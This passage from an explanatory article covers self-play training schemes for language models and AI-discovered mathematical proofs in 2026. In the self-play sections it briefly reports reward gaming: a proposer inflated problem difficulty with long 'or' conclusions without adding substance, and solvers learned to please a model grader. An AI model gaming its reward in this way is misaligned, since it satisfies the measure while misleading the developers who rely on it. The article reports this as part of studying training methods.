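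reward = (1 − s) × Guide's score

The difficulty part of the reward is zero if the solver never solves the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. This part is multiplied by the Guide's score, so a suitably difficult problem receives little reward if the Guide rates it as irrelevant or clumsy.

All three roles began as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean proofs. After 200 rounds, the solver had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove in four attempts each. But the solver had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and had trained on them throughout, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. According to a curve fitted to the results, self-play would eventually prove 67.1% of the statements, 7% more than reinforcement learning alone.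 Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the reinforcement learning run never proved.

Without an unsolved statement or the Guide, the proposer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. So a proposer can meet the difficulty target without teaching the solver anything useful. When the proposer saw the unsolved statements but had no Guide, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. A prover needs to establish only one of the alternatives, so such problems can look complicated without requiring a new idea.

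The Guide raised the predicted final score only from 65.5% to 67.1%, little more than the 1.1% uncertainty in the fitted curve. Most of the advantage over reinforcement learning therefore came from aiming the problems at unsolved statements. A proposer that did not learn helped less, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write. DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof used a fixed proposer like this.

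The proposer can also stop earning rewards because of how the solver is trained. When the solver was trained with CISPO, an algorithm that compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does, its answers quickly lost their variety. It then solved each problem on every attempt or on none, and the proposer's reward is zero in both cases. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

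The Guide supplies some of what a proof checker lacks, a judgment about which intermediate results are worth proving. But that judgment came partly from Bailey and colleagues, who read the problems from a long trial run, identified their faults, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those faults. They also expect a fixed Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because which intermediate results are useful will change as the solver improves.

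### Whether new problems contain anything to learn

Wei Liu and colleagues think that designers have concentrated too much on rewards. They argue that a loop can keep improving only if each round's problems contain more "learnable information" than the last. They define this through the shortest description of the data that a learner of limited size and computing power can find:

total length = length of the learned model + length of what the model fails to predict

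The first part, called epiplexity, measures structure that the learner can pick up and reuse, and the second measures what looks random to it. A million zeros have little of either, while a million coin tosses have a lot of randomness but almost no epiplexity. Good training problems have high epiplexity. The measure depends on the learner, so the same problem can have a lot of structure for a large model and look random to a small one.

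From this they derive three conditions for lasting improvement. First, setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and the solver's progress must feed back into setting and checking. Second, the model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, so it can learn more complex material. Third, the system must seek new outside information suited to its current weaknesses, because a closed loop only rearranges information already in the pretrained weights.

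In their experiment with Absolute Zero's three kinds of code problem, the estimated learnable information fluctuated over the rounds instead of rising steadily. This fits their diagnosis but does not test the remedy, since they did not build a system that met all three conditions. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

AlphaGo Zero shows that the second and third conditions cannot hold for every kind of self-play. Its network stayed the same size throughout each run, and it received no information beyond the rules, yet it improved for 40 days. The rules of Go are short, but their consequences are so complex that a program can keep discovering structure in them by computing. The conditions are more plausible for a language model that has to learn facts about the world, because it cannot discover those facts by computing alone.

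### Tasks without a single right answer

Advice, explanations and stories have no answer that a program could compare with a stored one. A common solution is to have another model grade the responses, but the solver then learns to please the grader. G-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, uses no grader in training. The proposer writes a request together with a hint, and the solver answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward measures how much less likely the hint makes the solver's first answer:

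reward = average over tokens of [ln(probability without hint) − ln(probability with hint)]

A value of 0.05, typical of the pairs kept for training, means that the hint made each token about 5% less likely on average. The idea is that a hint changes the answer most when the request is hard for the solver and the hint adds something the solver lacked. Extra penalties discourage long hints and repeated requests. The solver then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, so that it learns to write such answers without one.

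After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model. Four of the seven scores are versions of the same instruction-following test, so the average is weak evidence about open-ended writing. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Llama gained 3.7 points and Qwen lost half a point. Qwen improved on AIME 2025, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although less than a tenth of the training pairs were about mathematics.

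G-Zero avoids the grader's biases by assuming that an answer written with a hint is better than one written without it. But a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one, and the reward does not distinguish between them. The paper's mathematical guarantee also relies on the assumption that hints help, because it requires most of the hinted answers to be better.

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues instead trained the grader, called the Judge, along with the other two roles. Learning from its own scores would only confirm the Judge's biases, so they trained it on pairs of answers where the way each was produced suggests which is better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should be better than one the solver wrote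 in a single pass.

They used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. Leaving out ties, Claude preferred the solver's answer in 88% of the first kind of pair at the start and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21% of its comparisons in the first round and fewer than half until the fourth, so most of those early labels were wrong. Later it won 70% to 80%.

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round of the same study. With J-Zero, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. The run was still short, since the solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 150 in total, compared with more than 2,000 in ProRL.

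Despite its name, J-Zero also relies on a large amount of data. Its Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from preferences selected by people and AI systems. With this Judge left unchanged, J-Zero still achieved about 80% of its gain on checkable tasks, reaching a score of 52.7, and about 60% of its gain on open-ended ones, reaching 16.4. Training the Judge further made the improvement last longer, as the version with a fixed Judge levelled off after about three rounds.

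### Self-play from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes pretraining and starts from two small networks with random weights. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language in which every string of instructions runs without error. The other, the learner, trains to predict each next byte of the programs' output.

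Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for sequences that would change the learner's weights in a direction similar to their overall change over the second half of training so far. Rewarding sequences just for being hard to predict would favor random bytes, which are the hardest of all. Under this method, random bytes earn little reward because they push the weights in directions unrelated to the learner's earlier progress. Sequences that the learner already predicts well also earn little, because they cause almost no change.

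The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, sound and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its prediction error fell predictably with the amount of computation C:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor, the error that more computation cannot remove, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. For English text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values of α for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The self-play model's error therefore fell at a comparable rate, but towards a higher floor. The floor was higher because generated programs contain no information about facts such as English spelling or the capital of France.

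The learner's progress depended on the generator also learning. When the researchers drew programs at random from the same language, the learner improved much more slowly. The trained generator wrote a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random sampling produced none in 164 million programs. The generator's later output also contained more learnable information than its earlier output, by the measure that Wei Liu and colleagues use. This increase happened without any outside material to learn from, which is further evidence against their third condition as a general rule.

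The resulting learner is far from a useful language model. It could work out simple rules from examples, such as reversing a string or adding numbers, but it knew no facts and could not hold a conversation. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the models in the other experiments. Real data had a small role, since the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate based on the learner's prediction error on text and DNA.

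Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A network first trained by self-play needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings to converge, compared with 496 million for one that started with random weights. But the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison doesn't count the self-play itself.

### How close these systems come to AlphaGo Zero

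Only the system by Cowsik and colleagues starts from scratch, unlike the others described here. It can learn from the bytes that even random programs produce, much as AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play. But its training has no equivalent of winning a game, so it teaches prediction rather than how to reach a goal.

Like AlphaGo Zero, Absolute Zero and the Lean system have a judge outside the model. Python and Lean apply fixed rules that don't depend on the model. R-Zero and G-Zero have no such judge. J-Zero's Judge is a separate network, but it can be wrong, and it learns partly from the solver it assesses.

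None of these systems has AlphaGo Zero's tree search, which gave the network a better move to learn from in every position. G-Zero comes closest in form, because its solver learns to produce without help what it first produced with help. J-Zero also uses extra computation to assemble answers that improve on a first attempt, but these answers train the Judge, not the solver. Neither G-Zero nor J-Zero has an equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's game results, which could correct a search that had gone wrong.

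The proposer is also a poor substitute for an opponent. A Go player can make the game harder for the other player only by playing better, but a proposer can make a problem harder by making it longer or more confusing, without getting better at mathematics. This is why designers keep adding repetition penalties, example questions and a Guide.

The Lean system is probably the closest match, since it combines an exact checker with a proposer that adapts to the solver, and it kept improving for 200 rounds. But it began with a model already trained to write proofs, and it needed a list of human-chosen statements to direct its practice, whereas in Go the goal of winning was enough.

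## What mathematics discovered by AI systems adds to the evidence

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot simply have repeated their pretraining text. The proofs are still compatible with the sharpening view, which holds that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model could produce in enough attempts, because a base model might occasionally produce a proof that nobody has written. Whether reinforcement learning made these proofs possible depends on how developers trained the systems. Google DeepMind has described the training of AlphaProof, but that system solved competition problems that some people can also solve. OpenAI has disclosed very little about how it trained the models that solved previously unsolved problems.

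### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

AlphaProof started from a pretrained network and writes its proofs in Lean. Most competition problems are in ordinary language, so DeepMind first translated them automatically into 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then searched for proofs step by step, and Lean rejected any step that did not follow. When a search succeeded, training made the network more likely to propose the steps of that proof, so later searches began with better suggestions. Nobody had to supply proofs of the statements, and even a mistranslated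 problem could be useful because it was still a precise statement to practise on.

The news article *DeepMind's latest* reports that after a few weeks of training, AlphaProof did well on most past competition problems but struggled with the hardest. For those, the team trained it further on variants of each problem. According to Rute's (2024) summary of an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, AlphaProof might, for example, first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues use the same name for training on majority votes, but Lean doesn't reward a wrong argument for being popular.

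AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero share a central loop in which a search finds better steps than the network would have chosen and the network learns from them. Both systems can check results exactly. AlphaProof has no opponent, but the variants partly replace one by supplying problems of suitable difficulty. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof needed pretraining and a large stock of human-written problems.

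Search with the existing network struggled on the hardest problems, which suggests that training on variants added something the search had not. But the training also used extra computing, so a fair comparison has to give the search the same amount of computing.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

The first prominent case came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives about

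n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one, with no special training for mathematics and no added procedure for searching through proof strategies.

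In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions and new results on ten problems. No one had made progress on the main questions in these problems for at least a decade. Finding all ten results would have cost about $2,000 in tokens.

A month later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether smooth motion can break down. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem.

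In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contain solutions or partial results for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, mostly with a single prompt per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. That is about as much as one of the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, so solving an open problem does not always take an enormous team of agents. The paper also counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. This matters because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying candidates one by one, but a proof of a general statement has to cover every case.

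Specialists had worked hard on some of these problems. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) lists five of the papers on percolation theory, which studies when random connections form an infinite cluster. Häggström had spent years on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them.

### Known methods in new combinations

A defender of the sharpening view can point out that the proofs draw heavily on methods already in the literature. Erdős's grid construction can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances, then used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these theorems well but were surprised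 that they had consequences for distances between points in a plane.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who helped to write a companion paper on the proof, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof improves our understanding of the subject. He thinks it shows that number theory has much more to offer such problems than mathematicians had suspected. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites another passage by Bloom in an email that appears in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. There, Bloom attributes AI's most surprising results to a wide knowledge of technique and the patience to persist with approaches that a person might dismiss as a waste of time.

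The Navier–Stokes proof owes even more to earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the strategy in a post on proofs by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used AI to solve related problems at about the same time. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, writes the equation of motion as

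N(u) = f

where u is the fluid's motion and f is the outside force. Starting from a known solution u₁, one adds a correction u₂ that varies over much shorter distances, chosen so that

N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0

The correction makes the motion more extreme but hardly changes the force. Repeating this at ever smaller scales leads to infinite speed. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced singularities this way, but the forces from all the steps did not add up to a smooth force. *Quanta* reports that both AI-assisted teams appear to have overcome this obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

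In this case, people supplied the most original idea and AI agents completed it. In the unit-distance proof, the model made the unexpected connection itself. The number theorist Arul Shankar takes that proof as evidence that current models are capable of "having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) likewise refers to "clever new ideas" in the October papers.

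If a person had connected these number systems to Erdős's problem, mathematicians would have called it a discovery. Yuan and colleagues count the systematic combination of existing abilities as a new skill, so by their standard the model's achievement also qualifies as new. But classifying the proof as a recombination does not explain how the model learned to find it. Pretraining could have supplied both the methods and a tendency to combine them, or it could have supplied the methods and reinforcement learning could have taught the model to combine them.

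It is too early to judge how new the ideas in some proofs are. In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that a first look suggests it uses the full power of modern work in two advanced fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians will need time to work out its strategy. Also in November, Alpöge and Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force. Tao describes that proof, by contrast, as following "one of the expected paths".

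### What the developers disclosed about training

OpenAI describes the agents in its Navier–Stokes work in detail but says almost nothing about how the model learned, and does not disclose what data or rewards it used. Training began on 28 August and was still under way when the proof appeared. During the search, OpenAI replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. The company says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

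The October release has the same gap. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he concludes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or could depend on Lean and synthetic data in ways that would not work outside mathematics.

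OpenAI staff disclosed slightly more about an earlier model, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes two of them. The researcher Alexander Wei credits "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and the use of more computation when the model answers, while his colleague Sébastien Bubeck describes the model as "a next-word prediction machine". These descriptions are compatible, since a language model still predicts one token at a time after reinforcement learning, but they suggest different explanations of the model's ability.

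Even Wei's phrase does not establish that the olympiad model was trained with RLVR. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and a program that compares final answers cannot check them. A developer could train on Lean proofs or use another model as the judge. The Chinese company MiniMax used a model as the judge for M3, which exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the same olympiad. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's paper, attributes the result to a better base model, a trained verifier, practice at refining proofs, and a search among candidate proofs. Because a trained verifier can be wrong, such training falls outside the strict definition of RLVR.

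### Why the credit is hard to divide

*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), quotes Buckmaster's remark that the Navier–Stokes proof is "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mainly through fast search and a largely hand-designed method of evaluating positions. AlphaZero later became superhuman at chess through self-play. The programs' scores alone would not show this difference in how they became strong. Similarly, a list of theorems proved by AI systems does not show how those systems were trained.

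The Navier–Stokes agents had a lot of help besides their training. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so some of the knowledge they used may have come from papers they looked up during the search. Researchers chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. About 100 agents had already solved a related problem, on fluids without friction, and the researchers gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents. Later, the researchers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

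Even with full records, there may be no single answer to how much of the result is due to reinforcement learning. This table shows invented numbers for how many of 100 open problems a system solves.

| Model | One attempt per problem | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 10 | 60 |

Reinforcement learning lets the system solve 10 more problems if it gets one attempt and 55 more if it can search. Search lets the base model solve 5 more problems and the trained model 50 more. Most of the 60 successes require both reinforcement learning and search, so how much credit each gets depends on which was added first. Pretraining's share of the credit also depends on this order, because without pretraining, reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reward.

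Pretraining and reinforcement learning can also overlap. If a developer adds proofs from an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning to the pretraining data, the next base model will learn things that were discovered through reinforcement learning. Comparing that base model with its version trained by reinforcement learning would then credit pretraining with those discoveries.

### Whether small experiments apply to the largest models

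Most of the experiments on coverage used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. The largest AI companies train at a far greater scale, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI now use much more of their computing for post-training and reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore plausibly contributed a great deal to the 2026 results, but the amount of computing used doesn't show what the models learned from it.

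GRPO needs occasional successes at any model size, but a developer with more computing power can make them more likely. R1-Zero had almost no chance of earning a reward on a problem it solved once in 10,000 attempts, because it made only about 26 attempts per problem. With a thousand times as many, it would have had more than a 90% chance of at least one success. A much larger training run could therefore regularly find solutions that a smaller one would almost always miss, even with the same algorithm.

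The losses of coverage in small experiments are less certain to recur at larger scale, because they may partly come from repeating a small set of problems, which a large company could avoid. But greater scale could also favour the sharpening view, because a better base model already solves more problems occasionally, leaving less for training to add. The chess experiments give some support to this, since pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. The 2026 theorems do not show which effect is stronger at the largest scale, because they were reported without results from the base models.

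### A comparison that would help to decide

A developer could test this by running a base model and its trained version on the same open problems, with the same number of tokens, the same tools and the same proof checker. The proof checker would rule out lucky guesses. The roughly 4,000 problems from October would be a good starting point, provided the models had not since been trained on the solutions. OpenAI has done something similar for the unit-distance problem, measuring how its models' success rate varied with the amount of computing. Measuring the base model in the same way would provide direct evidence on the dispute.

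The base model would need some help to make the test fair, because it might be able to do the mathematics but fail to follow instructions or write valid Lean. It could write in ordinary language, and another model could translate the result into Lean, as GPT-6 Astra did for the Navier–Stokes proof. But the translator must not repair gaps in the argument, or it would be doing some of the mathematics.

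If the base model proved most of the same theorems, the sharpening view would hold on problems much harder than AIME's. If it proved none, training would have expanded the model's abilities by the practical standard. Even then, training might only have made the model somewhat more reliable at steps it already knew, since a small gain at each step can make a long proof far more likely to succeed. The test should include easier theorems with shorter proofs, to show how quickly the base model's success rate falls as proofs get longer.

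A second comparison would apply the same reinforcement learning to versions of the base model with less pretraining, as Shen and colleagues did in chess. Only the companies can do this with their unreleased models, but other researchers could try it on a smaller scale with open systems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes one that combines tree search with reinforcement learning based on whether Lean accepts a proof, so researchers could test the effect of each separately.
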